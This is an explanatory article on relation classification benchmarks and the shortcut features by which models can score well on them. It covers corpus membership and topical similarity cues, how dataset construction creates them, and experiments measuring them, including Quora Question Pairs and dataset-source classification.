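# Relation classification benchmarks that models can solve from the corpus or the topic instead of the relation

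## What is relation classification, and what counts as a shortcut?

Relation classification is the natural language processing task of deciding which relation, if any, holds between two items, such as texts, words or named entities (people, companies, places). A question-and-answer website needs it to merge duplicate questions, and a firm building a database from news reports needs it to work out who founded which company. Researchers compare models (programs that learn the task from examples) on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of pairs with correct labels. A pair is positive if the relation holds and negative if it does not.

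In many relation classification benchmarks, the positive and negative pairs differ in more than the relation. They may come from different websites, or the two items may share a topic only in the positive pairs. A model can use that difference to pick the right label without identifying how the two items are related.

### The pairs and their labels

Detecting duplicate questions is perhaps the simplest case. In Quora Question Pairs, one of the tasks in *GLUE* (2018), a widely used set of language benchmarks, the model has to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications* (Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "What can make Physics easy to learn?" and "How can you make physics easy to learn?", which counts as a duplicate. "Why is physics hard to learn?" would not be a duplicate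 of either, although it has the same topic and most of the same words.

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a reader given one sentence, the premise, would conclude that a second sentence, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SNLI dataset, whose premises are photo captions. The instructions to the people who wrote the hypotheses use the example caption "Two dogs are running through a field." Given that caption, "There are animals outdoors" is true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false.

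Even these labels depend on a convention about when two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking. But Bowman and colleagues point out that if we always assume a single event, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment also contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch. They reduced the problem by basing the premise and hypothesis on the same scene.

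Argumentative relation classification is the task of deciding whether one statement supports or attacks another. *Classifying Argumentative Relations Using Logical Mechanisms and Argumentation Schemes* (Jo, Bang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example claim "Walmart's stock price will rise", which "Walmart generated record revenue" supports and "Walmart had low net incomes" attacks. All three sentences are about Walmart's finances, so their topic doesn't help distinguish support from attack. Topic may help a good deal with the label "none", which some versions of the task add. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reserves that label for pairs with no directed argumentative relation, and treats the two directions of a pair as separate predictions (a reason can support a conclusion without the conclusion supporting the reason). *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argument tasks for large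 language models, has one task for deciding only whether two sentences are related and another for deciding whether related sentences support or attack each other. The prompt in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (2026) states that two units that merely share a topic have no relation.

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts, such as two anonymous letters. The letters' topics should not affect the answer, since one person may complain about a noodle bar in one and a tax bill in the other.

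A common relation between single words is "is a kind of", which linguists call hypernymy. For example, a sparrow is a kind of bird, so (sparrow, bird) is a positive example. The reversed pair (bird, sparrow) is a negative example, and so is (sparrow, wing), even though those two words are closely connected.

In relation classification, a model labels the relation between two named entities in a sentence. In "John Doe lives in Miami", the example in *Re-TACRED* (2021), the model has to find the relation between a person and a city. The TACRED dataset, which *Re-TACRED* revises, has 41 relations and a label for no relation. Each relation applies only to certain types of entity, so the types narrow the choice, but they often leave more than one candidate. *Learning from Context or Names?* (2020) includes a sentence about a woman whose family was from Arkansas and who was born in Washington state.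 The right label is "state of birth", but "state of residence" would fit the two types equally well.

*SemEval-2010 Task 8* (Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues, 2019) sets a similar task for common nouns, and one of its examples shows how a small difference in wording can change the label. The relation is between content and container when somebody comes home and the apples "were already put in the basket", but between a thing and its destination when the apples "were quickly put in the basket".

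### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark needs labels that people agree on. For about a tenth of SNLI, Bowman and colleagues had four more people label each pair and kept a label if at least three of the five judgments matched, which happened in 98% of cases. Hendrickx and colleagues had two people label every example and discarded those without a consensus. These checks guard against wrong labels, but not against features that happen to correlate with the correct ones.

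The builders then divide the pairs into a training set, which the model learns from, and a separate test set, which researchers use to score it. SNLI has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 test pairs, and another 10,000 for adjusting models during development. Hendrickx and colleagues released 8,000 of their 10,717 examples for training and kept the rest for testing. Both sets usually come from the same collection, often through a random split, so they are statistically similar. Benchmarks differ in how much text the two sets share. In SNLI, each original caption occurs in only one of the sets. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) describes its own division of the Quora questions as harder than the one in *GLUE*, because no question occurs in both training and test.

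Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model labels correctly. It flatters a model when one label is much more common than the others: *GLUE* reports that 63% of the Quora pairs are negative, so the fixed answer "not a duplicate" would be right about 63% of the time. For this reason *GLUE* also reports the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the pairs labelled "duplicate" by the model that really are duplicates, and recall is the share of the real duplicates that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

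F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Always answering "not a duplicate" finds no duplicates, so its F1 is zero. Always answering "duplicate" has a recall of 100% and a precision of 37%, which gives an F1 of about 54%. A fixed answer can therefore set a high baseline for F1, too. *Benchmarks for Pirá 2.0, a Reading Comprehension Dataset about the Ocean* (2023) treats F1 as a better measure than accuracy for unbalanced classes. In one of its tasks, which is to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, putting every question in the larger class scores 85.84 out of 100. When there are many relations, researchers often compute F1 for each and take the plain average (macro-averaged F1), so that a rare relation counts as much as a frequent one.

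A high test score shows that a model has a rule that works on new pairs from the same collection. The relation is one such rule, but there may be others. People may take a high score as evidence that the model has learned the relation because those who checked the labels say they express it, and because the model has not seen the test pairs and so cannot simply have memorised the answers. The model must then have learned something general, and the relation is the obvious candidate.

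### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of this gap, for images and other data as well as for language. It sorts the rules a model might learn by which data they work on. Many fail even on the training set. Some fit the training set but fail on the test set, which is overfitting. Shortcuts succeed on both but fail on data that differ systematically from the training set (out-of-distribution data), where the intended rule still works.

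Their toy example is a set of pictures in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The two classes can be separated by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A test set built the same way cannot show which of these rules a model has learned. People pick shape as the intended rule, but nothing in the training pictures singles it out.

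In relation classification, a shortcut is a rule that scores well on a benchmark without using the relation that the benchmark is meant to test. Zhu and colleagues give an example for the two physics questions. A model should call them duplicates because they mean nearly the same thing, but it could do so because both contain "can", "to" and a question mark. The benchmark scores only the answer, so the model gets the same score either way. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts slightly differently, by their failure on different data. A rule that ignores the relation will often fail on other datasets, but it may still work on one whose makers collected their pairs in the same way.

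A spurious correlation is the pattern in the data that makes a shortcut work. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, states the usual intuition that spuriously correlated features are "useful in the training data but unreliable in general", then shows how hard it is to define this precisely. Under one purely statistical proposal, which he takes from Gardner and colleagues and slightly generalises, a single feature X is spuriously correlated with the label Y if P(Y | X) differs from P(Y), that is, if knowing the feature alone changes the probability of the label.

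Under a causal definition, by contrast, a feature is spurious if changing it alone does not change the label. Suppose reviewers who mostly like pizza write "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise, so both are spurious under the statistical definition. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it a complaint, so only "pizza" is spurious under the causal definition. Eisenstein concludes that any meaningful definition requires knowledge of the task.

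*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of spurious feature, and the difference is important for relations. Some features, like the punctuation in a review, are irrelevant to the label, and an ideal model would ignore them. Others, like negation words, are necessary but not sufficient for the right answer, so even an ideal model has to use them.

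### A cue in the data and a cue in use

A cue is a feature that predicts the label. Three claims about cues are easy to confuse: that a dataset contains the cue, that a model uses it, and that the model would fail without it. Negation in inference benchmarks helps to distinguish them. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced training data (sentences that online workers wrote for the purpose) but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

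Researchers can show that a dataset contains a cue by counting, for example by tallying the hypotheses with "not" or "nobody" under each label, without running a model. For cues that are harder to list, they use a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of the input, such as the hypothesis without the premise. *Dissecting Content and Context in Argumentative Relation Analysis* (2019) uses the text around two arguments without the arguments themselves. The baseline's score shows how well a model can do without comparing the two texts.

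Changing the premise can show whether a model relies on the cue. Suppose the hypothesis is "The dogs are not outdoors". If the premise describes dogs running through a field, the hypothesis contradicts it. A model that reacts to "not" gets this right, and so does a model that compares the sentences. If the premise instead describes dogs asleep in a kitchen, the hypothesis follows from it, but the model that reacts to "not" still answers "contradiction".

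Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine a person learning a task from examples that make cheating possible. If the teacher hides the relevant part of each example, the learner has to cheat, but a learner who sees everything may still learn to do the task properly. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore treat a strong partial-input baseline as a warning that the full model might be ignoring the rest of the input, not as proof that it is.

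The claim that the model would fail without the cue is stronger still. A model might rely on "not" when the word appears and compare the sentences when it does not, so removing the cue would reduce its accuracy only slightly. A poor result on new data does not establish that the model needed the cue, because the new pairs may be harder or use unfamiliar words. This ambiguity affects the cross-corpus test, in which researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on another with labels for the same task.

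### Corpus and topic

Texts often carry traces of their corpus, the collection they come from, in their spelling, length, layout or tone. A corpus membership cue is information about which corpus a text came from, where this predicts the label. For example, a benchmark for support between arguments might take its positive pairs from a debating website and its negative pairs from newspapers. A model that recognises newspaper prose can then label every pair without considering whether one argument supports the other. This is a single-item cue, because one text is enough to predict the label. It would be a match cue if both sources supplied texts for both labels, but positive pairs always joined two texts from the same source and negative pairs never did. Neither text would then predict the label alone, so the model would have to detect whether the two sources match.

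Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on the rate of pneumonia there. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, give a subtler example in which professional critics write beer reviews formally and give low ratings, so a formal tone by itself suggests a bad review.

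Corpus membership in this sense differs from whether a text was in a model's training data. A model that saw the test pairs during training may reproduce their labels from memory, even if the dataset contains no cue. A corpus membership cue works on texts the model has never seen, provided their origin is recognisable. Testing on fresh pairs collected from the same sources in the same way would therefore rule out memorisation but leave the cue intact.

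A topical similarity cue is the degree to which two texts are about the same subject, when this predicts the label. It usually comes from how dataset builders choose negative examples. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) observe in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* that most sentence pairs drawn at random are unrelated. So if the negatives are random pairs and the positives are true duplicates, a model that checks only whether two questions share a subject will do nearly as well as one that checks whether they are the same question.

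Under the distinction that Joshi and colleagues draw, corpus and topic are different kinds of cue. A good model would disregard whether a text came from a newspaper or a debating website, because that has no bearing on whether the text supports a claim. When detecting duplicate questions, however, a good model has to consider topic, because two questions on different subjects cannot be duplicates. It goes wrong only if it relies on topic alone and also accepts "Why is physics hard to learn?" as a duplicate. Jo and colleagues take a similar view of arguments, regarding thematic correlations as by-products of support and attack and looking for the core in the logical relation between the statements. A shared topic is neither necessary nor sufficient for shared authorship, since one person can write on two subjects and two people can write on the same one.

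## How does building a benchmark tie the label to the corpus or the topic?

A benchmark needs both positive and negative pairs, but builders can rarely get enough positives by drawing texts at random, because two random texts almost never have the relation. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* estimates that about 1 in 190,000 of all possible pairs of Quora questions are duplicates, and that about 1 in 57,000 of all possible pairs of a question and a Wikipedia sentence match a question with its answer. Even if 1 pair in 10,000 were positive, people would have to label 10,000 random pairs on average to find one.

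Builders therefore tend to collect positives and negatives by different procedures. They may search for likely duplicates, ask people to write a sentence that fits a given label, or take pairs that a website already links and swap the partners to get negatives. Zhang and colleagues point out that a badly designed procedure leaves a pattern in the dataset that reveals the label.

They describe the process as a filter. Imagine a stream of candidate pairs from several websites, where the website has no bearing on whether a pair is related. For each candidate the builder wants either a positive or a negative, and which one depends only on the website. The builder keeps the pair if its label fits and discards it if not. It follows from their equations that:

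odds of "related" in the benchmark, given the website = odds of "related" among all candidates × odds that the builder wanted a positive from that website

Suppose a builder draws candidate pairs from a debating website and a newspaper archive, and half of the candidates in each source are related. If the builder selects pairs so that 80% of those kept from the website are positive but only 20% of those kept from the archive are, the selection creates a connection between source and label that did not exist among the candidates.

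### When the label follows the corpus

The simplest way to create a corpus membership cue is to take the second text of each negative pair from a different corpus. Suppose a builder has pairs of arguments from a debating website (corpus A), in which one argument supports the other. To make negatives, the builder keeps the first argument and replaces the second with a sentence from a newspaper (corpus B).

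| Label | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Related | A | A |
| Unrelated | A | B |

This is a single-item cue because a model can score 100% by recognising newspaper prose in the second text. The first text doesn't help predict the label, since it comes from the debating website under both labels. A researcher who ran a partial-input baseline only on the first texts would get 50% and might wrongly conclude that the benchmark had no such cue.

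Now suppose that both corpora supply positives, and that every negative joins a text from one corpus with a text from the other.

| Label | First text | Second text | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | A | A | 25% |
| Related | B | B | 25% |
| Unrelated | A | B | 25% |
| Unrelated | B | A | 25% |

This is a match cue. A baseline that sees either text alone scores 50%, but the rule "same corpus means related" scores 100%.

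A model has to combine the two texts to use a match cue. If it only scored each text separately and added the two scores, the totals for A–A and B–B would both have to be above some threshold, and the totals for A–B and B–A below it. This is impossible, because the A–A and B–B totals have the same sum as the A–B and B–A totals. A model that scores well on such a benchmark has therefore compared the two texts in some way, though perhaps only their style.

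Benchmark builders have little reason to create this pattern fully, but they can create it partly by pooling corpora. If the positives come from within each of two equally large corpora and the negatives are random pairs from the pool, half of the negatives will pair items from different corpora. The same-corpus rule then gets all the positives and half the negatives right, for an accuracy of 75% if there are as many positives as negatives. With five equally large corpora, it would score 90%.

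A cue can also arise when nobody has invented any negatives at all. Two research groups may each label genuine pairs from their own source, and a third may merge the results to get a larger dataset. If positives are common in one source and rare in the other, the merged data might look like this:

| Dataset | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Answer by dataset | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | Related | 800 of 1,000 |
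| B | 200 | 800 | Unrelated | 800 of 1,000 |

The merged dataset is perfectly balanced, so always giving the same answer scores 50%, but predicting the label from the source dataset scores 80%. This is again a single-item cue, because either text alone is enough to identify the source. Accuracy doesn't always reveal this cue. If the shares of positives were 80% and 60%, the best answer would be "related" for both datasets, so knowing the source would score 70%, the same as always answering "related". The source would still carry information about the label, and a model could use it in borderline cases.

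*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) studies this problem in medical notes from two institutions, which differ both in their language and in how often the notes record drug abuse. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, present software that merges sources with a chosen degree of imbalance. They also split the shortcut into two steps. For those features of a text that have nothing to do with the label, such as its style,

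P(related | style) = sum over datasets of P(related | dataset) × P(dataset | style)

The model has to infer the dataset from the style and have learned how common positives are in that dataset. If the style makes dataset A 90% likely in the example above, the probability of "related" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. If the shares of positives change after training, the model still identifies the dataset as well as before, but it uses the old shares.

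In one test, Tan and colleagues divided MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset of sentence pairs from several genres, into fiction and everything else. They sampled the training pairs so that one label was about four times as common on one side of the divide as on the other (roughly 80% and 20%), then reversed the ratio for testing. On the reversed test set, BERT, a language model from 2018, was right in only 36% of cases in the group where it did worst. Predicting from genre alone would be right 20% of the time overall on that test set. The gap between results on the ordinary and reversed test data persisted throughout training, so BERT evidently relied on genre, although it's hard to tell from these numbers how much it had also learned about entailment.

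### When the label follows the topic

Building a benchmark can tie the label to the topic in the same way as to the corpus, though there are usually many more topics than corpora. Related texts tend to share a topic more often than random texts do. *Matching the Blanks* (2019), which trains models on pairs of sentences that mention named entities, notes that most random pairs are very unlikely to be even remotely related in topic. The same applies to next sentence prediction, in which a model has to distinguish the actual next sentence from a random one.

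A small calculation shows how much the cue is worth. Assume that half the pairs in a benchmark are positive and that the two texts of a positive pair always share a topic. The negatives are random negatives, and the texts cover k equally common topics, so the two texts of a negative pair share a topic with probability 1/k. The rule "same topic means related" gets every positive right, and every negative except those that share a topic by chance:

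accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 1/k)

The score is 97.5% with 20 topics and 99.5% with 100. Real topics differ in size, which makes chance matches more frequent, and the two texts of a real positive pair may be about different topics. Both would lower the score somewhat.

The obvious remedy is to add matched negatives, which here means unrelated pairs on the same topic. If they make up a share h of all negatives, the rule gets all of them wrong, and its accuracy becomes:

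accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − h) × (1 − 1/k)

| Share of matched negatives (h) | Accuracy of the topic rule with 20 topics |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% |
| 0.25 | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 73.75% |
| 0.9 | 54.75% |
| 1 | 50% |

Even when half the negatives are matched, then, topic alone is worth almost 24 points more than guessing.

*CoDEx* (2020) measured a similar effect for relations between entities. The benchmark contains facts from the database Wikidata, each made up of an entity, a relation and a second entity. One of its tasks is to tell true facts from false ones, and its makers tested five models on three kinds of false fact. When they replaced the second entity with a random one, accuracy was between 97% and 99%. When they drew the replacement according to how often each entity occurs as the second entity in a fact, accuracy was about 92% to 93%. On hard negatives, which are plausible but false,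 it was 80% to 84%.

The first of these drops is probably due partly to a single-item cue. An entity picked at random is often one that seldom appears second in any fact, so the second entity alone suggests that the fact is false. Drawing replacements by frequency should remove most of that cue. The further drop on hard negatives is harder to interpret, because even a model that has learned the relation would find plausible falsehoods harder to reject.

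*CoDEx* is from 2020, and newer models may do better on its hard negatives. But any system that can recognise a topic would score 97.5% on a benchmark with 20 topics and random negatives.

In practice, the same rule can be nearly useless. Suppose a firm searches a collection for arguments that support a given claim, and looks only at 10,000 texts on the same topic, of which 100 support the claim. The topic rule accepts all 10,000, so its precision is 1%. On the benchmark with 20 topics and only random negatives, its precision is about 95%, since it accepts 50 wrong pairs for every 1,000 right ones. Its recall is 100% in both cases. The relation is the same, but the benchmark contains hardly any unrelated pairs on the same topic, which are the pairs the firm needs the model to reject.

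*High-throughput relation extraction algorithm development associating knowledge articles and electronic health records* (2020) recommends training on negatives that are as similar to the positives as possible. Negatives that differ too much from the positives are too easy to distinguish, and the resulting classifier is not discriminating enough on new relations.

However, negatives that all match the topic aren't representative, and they give a model little reason to learn that a sentence on another subject can't be the answer. In WikiQA, a dataset for deciding whether a sentence answers a question, the candidate sentences come from a Wikipedia article that is probably relevant to the question, so the negatives mostly share its topic. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* trained four models from around 2019 on such pairs, then tested them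 on the questions paired with sentences from all the articles. At a threshold that found 20% of the true answers, none of the models had a precision above 6.5% (or above 3.5% in the same test on Quora questions). One model confidently matched "what is gravy made of?" with a sentence about the ingredients of amaretto.

### Why training settles on the cue

A model can learn to use this cue because training changes it step by step to lower the loss, a number that is large when the model assigns a low probability to the correct label. The loss depends only on the model's answers, not on how it arrived at them. If positives always join two texts from A and negatives always join a text from A with one from B, the model can bring the loss down to zero by recognising the corpus, just as it could by identifying the relation.

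When the cue is imperfect, a model that uses the relation can do better than one that uses only the cue, but the advantage may be small. A model that gives every pair a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.69. In the benchmark with 20 topics and random negatives, a model that knows only the topics can reduce the loss to about 0.10, which is roughly 85% of the possible improvement. The relation is needed only for the negatives that share a topic by chance, which make up one training pair in 40.

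The corpus or topic also tends to be easier to detect than the relation. The tone of a debating website shows in almost any sentence from it, and a text's topic shows in its nouns. Telling whether one argument supports another requires working out what each claims and how the claims relate. If a model gets most labels right from the corpus or topic early in training, it has less to gain from learning to identify the relation.

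Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect during training. They used three datasets of single texts: notes on drug abuse, hospital notes for predicting deaths, and posts that may contain hate speech. In each, the share of positives differed between two sources. Accuracy was high from early in training on test data with the same imbalance, but it rose slowly or even fell on test data with the imbalance reversed. The model never did nearly as well on the reversed data, so stopping training earlier or later would not have helped.

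### How strong a cue has to be

Even a rare cue can have an effect. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to classify the reviews as positive or negative. In each run, they inserted one "good" actor's name only in positive training reviews and one "bad" actor's name only in negative ones. They then tested the model on three versions of about 10,000 other reviews, with the original name, the good actor's name or the bad actor's name.

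When the planted names appeared in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, the model's accuracy on the original test reviews was 77%. Accuracy fell from 84% to 54% when positive reviews mentioned the bad actor, and from 70% to 33% when negative reviews mentioned the good actor. Planting the names in 0.1% of the training reviews already had a clear effect, and at 1% the model got every review with a misleading name wrong.

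Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the purity of the cue, the share of an actor's training reviews that carry the expected label. At a frequency of 0.1% and a purity of 80%, misleading names still lowered accuracy by 4 points. The merged datasets above also have a purity of 80%, since 80% of the pairs in each have its more common label, but their cue appears in every pair rather than in 0.1% of texts.

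The effect seems to come partly from how the model processes the names. Eshuijs and colleagues traced it to a few components in the later layers that respond to the name and push the answer towards a label before the model has processed the whole review. Switching off these components reduced the average loss of accuracy from about 30 points to 6.

Corpus and topic cues are less distinct than a name and are spread over a whole text. Zhou and colleagues tested BERT on cues like these. In one experiment, they had another language model rewrite texts in a formal or casual style, and made the formal version more likely for higher restaurant ratings or stronger emotions. When they reversed this link in a second test set, accuracy fell from 61% to 42% on the ratings and from 89% to 30% on the emotions. In another experiment, the task was to rate how a beer felt in the mouth, and the irrelevant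 cue was whether an added passage discussed the beer's aroma or its appearance. Reversing that cue lowered accuracy from 79% to 66%. They also tested larger models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and found that larger models were not reliably more robust.

### Which of two features a model learns

In these experiments, a model could in principle always do better with the intended feature than with the cue, because the cue was rare or did not always match the label. In 2026, researchers removed that advantage. They took 37 features of a text, each with two values, and combined them in pairs so that either feature predicted the label perfectly. For example, they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to separate Spanish computer code from English prose, and then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model had learned to separate Spanish from English. It could not have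 used topic to separate the training passages, because those under both labels covered the same topics.

The researchers measured the margin by which a model preferred one feature to the other on the test passages, in log-odds, and found that they could approximate it with a single number s for each feature:

margin of feature 1 over feature 2 ≈ s₁ − s₂

The numbers work much like chess ratings. The researchers left out a pair, fitted the numbers to the remaining pairs and predicted the winner of the pair they had left out. They were right for 92.4% of pairs when they had trained the whole model, and for 96.5% when they had trained only a simple classifier on the model's internal activations.

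Language and spelling with digits in place of letters, which both show in every part of a passage, were among the strongest features. Whether the passage contained false statements and whether a reply wrongly agreed with the user were among the weakest. Making every sentence a blatant lie helped the fully trained model somewhat but rarely changed the outcome when the other feature was much stronger. How far a feature moved the average activations largely matched its strength for the simple classifier, but explained much less of the fully trained model's behavior.

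This fits the idea that models favour what is easy to extract, and it suggests that they would readily use a corpus cue, which also runs through the whole text. The evidence is provisional. An automated research system did part of the work by running experiments that a person had designed, and the researchers thought at least one of their conclusions was more likely than not to be wrong, although they were about 80% confident in the overall picture.

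They also tried to steer the model by adding a third group of training passages, in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the weaker one. Matched negatives serve the same purpose in a benchmark, since they share a topic but are labelled "unrelated". For nearly every pair of competing features, the extra passages shifted the model towards the intended one, and in 69% of cases the model also handled the combination it had never seen. The method failed systematically when the unwanted feature was much stronger.

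The actor names, the writing styles and these 37 features are all properties of a single text. Relations and match cues, such as "same corpus" or "same topic", are properties of a pair of texts. The experiments therefore apply most directly to cues in a single text, and they don't show how readily a model would learn a match cue instead of learning how the two texts are related.

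## When does a model recognise the corpus instead of the relation?

A model can use corpus membership as a cue only if it can tell from a text which corpus it came from. Researchers check this with dataset classification, in which they train a classifier to predict which of several corpora a text came from. Torralba and Efros introduced the experiment for photographs in 2011, and others have since repeated it with text.

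### How well a classifier can name a text's source

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model with 160 million parameters to identify the source of a text. In the easiest version, it chose among six sources that developers combine to train large language models: two general web collections, arXiv papers, GitHub code, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It was right 98.25% of the time. These sources are easy to tell apart, since code looks nothing like an encyclopedia article. If a benchmark took its positives from one of them and its negatives from another, a model could get almost every label right by recognising the source.

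The harder versions used collections built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with similar methods of extraction, filtering and deduplication. The classifier was right 74.76% of the time with three collections (C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb), where guessing would score 33%, and 60.70% with five, where guessing would score 20%. Mansour and Heckel also gave two machine learning researchers examples from C4 and FineWeb to study, then asked them to sort 50 new texts from each. The researchers averaged 63%, while the classifier reached about 88%. A model may therefore find a cue that separates two sources even when a benchmark builder reads a sample from them and notices no difference.

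To find out which features reveal a text's source, Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the C4 and FineWeb texts, then trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 83.2% when the model rewrote sentence by sentence and kept the layout, and to 79.5% when it rewrote more freely. It fell to 66.0% when the instructions also discouraged lists and line breaks. When a simple script stripped the layout from the original texts, accuracy was 72.4%. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only how often each word occurs, reached 63.5%. Layout and vocabulary both carry traces of the source, so cleaning up the layout removes only part of the cue.

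Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested whether a classifier could tell apart seven datasets of English conversations between people and chatbots. The conversations came from volunteers using free services, users who had chosen to share them, and paid workers. Suh and Chang deleted telltale markers, such as one dataset's placeholders for names, and hid the chatbots' replies, so that only the users' own words remained. They then trained a linear classifier on the internal representations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The classifier identified the right dataset 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

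The datasets were not equally recognisable. The classifier found 86.0% of the conversations with paid workers, but only 25.7% of those in the larger of two releases from the same free service, which it often confused with the smaller one. On three of the datasets, where guessing would score 33.3%, Suh and Chang varied what the classifier could see:

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
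| All user messages | 72.5% |
| User messages in lower case | 71.9% |
| Only the first user message | 68.8% |
| Only the number of turns and of user words | 38.8% |
| User messages with the markers restored | 78.7% |
| User messages and the chatbot's replies | 94.2% |

The source is also quick to learn. With only 400 training conversations per dataset, instead of 40,000, accuracy was already 65.3%.

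In one experiment, Suh and Chang sorted the conversations by topic, by what the user wanted to do and by how later messages followed up on earlier ones. For each pair of datasets, they then selected subsets with similar distributions of these categories and of conversation length. Accuracy at telling the two datasets apart fell by only 3.0 to 6.0 points and stayed between 74.9% and 83.2%, against 50% for guessing. So if a benchmark's negatives come from a different source than its positives, matching them by topic probably won't hide where they came from.

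These accuracies give a rough idea of what a corpus cue is worth. Take the merged dataset from the previous section, in which 80% of the pairs from one source and 20% of those from the other are positive. If a model identifies the source with probability a, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the label, then predicting the label from the source scores:

accuracy = 0.8 × a + 0.2 × (1 − a)

This is 73% for two sources as distinguishable as C4 and FineWeb (a = 88%), and 58% for two as similar as the releases from the same free service, which the classifier told apart 62.8% of the time.

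A match cue suffers more from mistakes, because the model has to place both texts. In the previous section's example of a match cue, the model judges correctly whether the corpora match if it places both texts correctly or both wrongly. If its mistakes on the two texts are independent, then:

accuracy = a² + (1 − a)²

The result is 79% for a = 88%, but only 53% for a = 62.8%. Both results are probably too high for relation benchmarks, many of which consist of single sentences. A sentence contains far fewer clues to its origin than the texts in C4, which average 477 tokens (words or pieces of words).

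### The Quora question pairs

Mansour and Heckel, like Suh and Chang, trained their classifiers to identify the source, so these results don't show that a model trained on relations uses it. Showing that requires a benchmark where the source predicts the label, and a test that varies the source cue while keeping the relation the same.

Zhang and colleagues provided both for the Quora question pairs. Quora says its original sampling method returned many more duplicates than non-duplicates, so the company added more non-duplicates. Some of these were pairs of "related questions", which are about similar topics but do not mean the same thing. The duplicates and non-duplicates therefore came partly from different procedures, although all the questions came from one website.

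Zhang and colleagues found the trace in how the dataset pairs questions, not in the questions' wording. For each pair, they used three numbers: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second does, and how many other questions the dataset pairs with both. Suppose the dataset pairs question 1 with questions 2, 3 and 5, and question 2 with questions 1, 3, 4 and 6. Question 1 occurs three times, question 2 occurs four times, and they share one partner, question 3.

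A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) labelled 79.63% of the test pairs correctly using only these three numbers, without the text of either question. Half of the test pairs were duplicates, so giving every pair the same label would have scored 50%. A random forest with 15 simple features of the text, such as the number of shared words and the difference in length, scored 68.20%. A neural network of the time that used the text of both questions scored 82.58%, about 3 points more than the random forest without the text.

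The number of shared partners was the most informative feature and reached 79.66% by itself. Without it, the two question frequencies still reached 74.75%. Pairs of two frequent questions were usually duplicates, while pairs of a frequent and a rare question usually were not. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the added negatives caused this pattern, because the "related questions" may have brought in many questions that occur in only a few pairs. This is a hypothesis, since they did not know every detail of how Quora built the dataset.

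A website that wants to merge duplicate questions could not use this pattern, because the three numbers describe which pairs Quora happened to put into the dataset. Zhang and colleagues computed them from all the pairs, including the test pairs. But the numbers were important in a public competition on the dataset, so the rankings partly reflected how well entrants had exploited the way the data was built.

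Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on five other datasets and also tried more elaborate features of the network that the pairs form. SICK appears twice in their results because it has separate labels for how closely two sentences are related in meaning and for inference. MultiNLI has two test sets, one with the genres of the training data and one with other genres.

| Dataset | Most common label | Three numbers | More elaborate features |
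|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 50.00% | 79.63% | 80.47% |
| ByteDance (fake news) | 68.59% | 78.24% | 85.73% |
| SICK, relatedness | 50.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% |
| SNLI | 33.7% | 36.6% | 39.1% |
| MSRP (paraphrases) | 66.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| SICK, inference | 56.7% | 56.7% | 57.5% |
| MultiNLI, same genres | 35.6% | 32.1% | 32.7% |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 36.5% | 31.1% | 33.8% |

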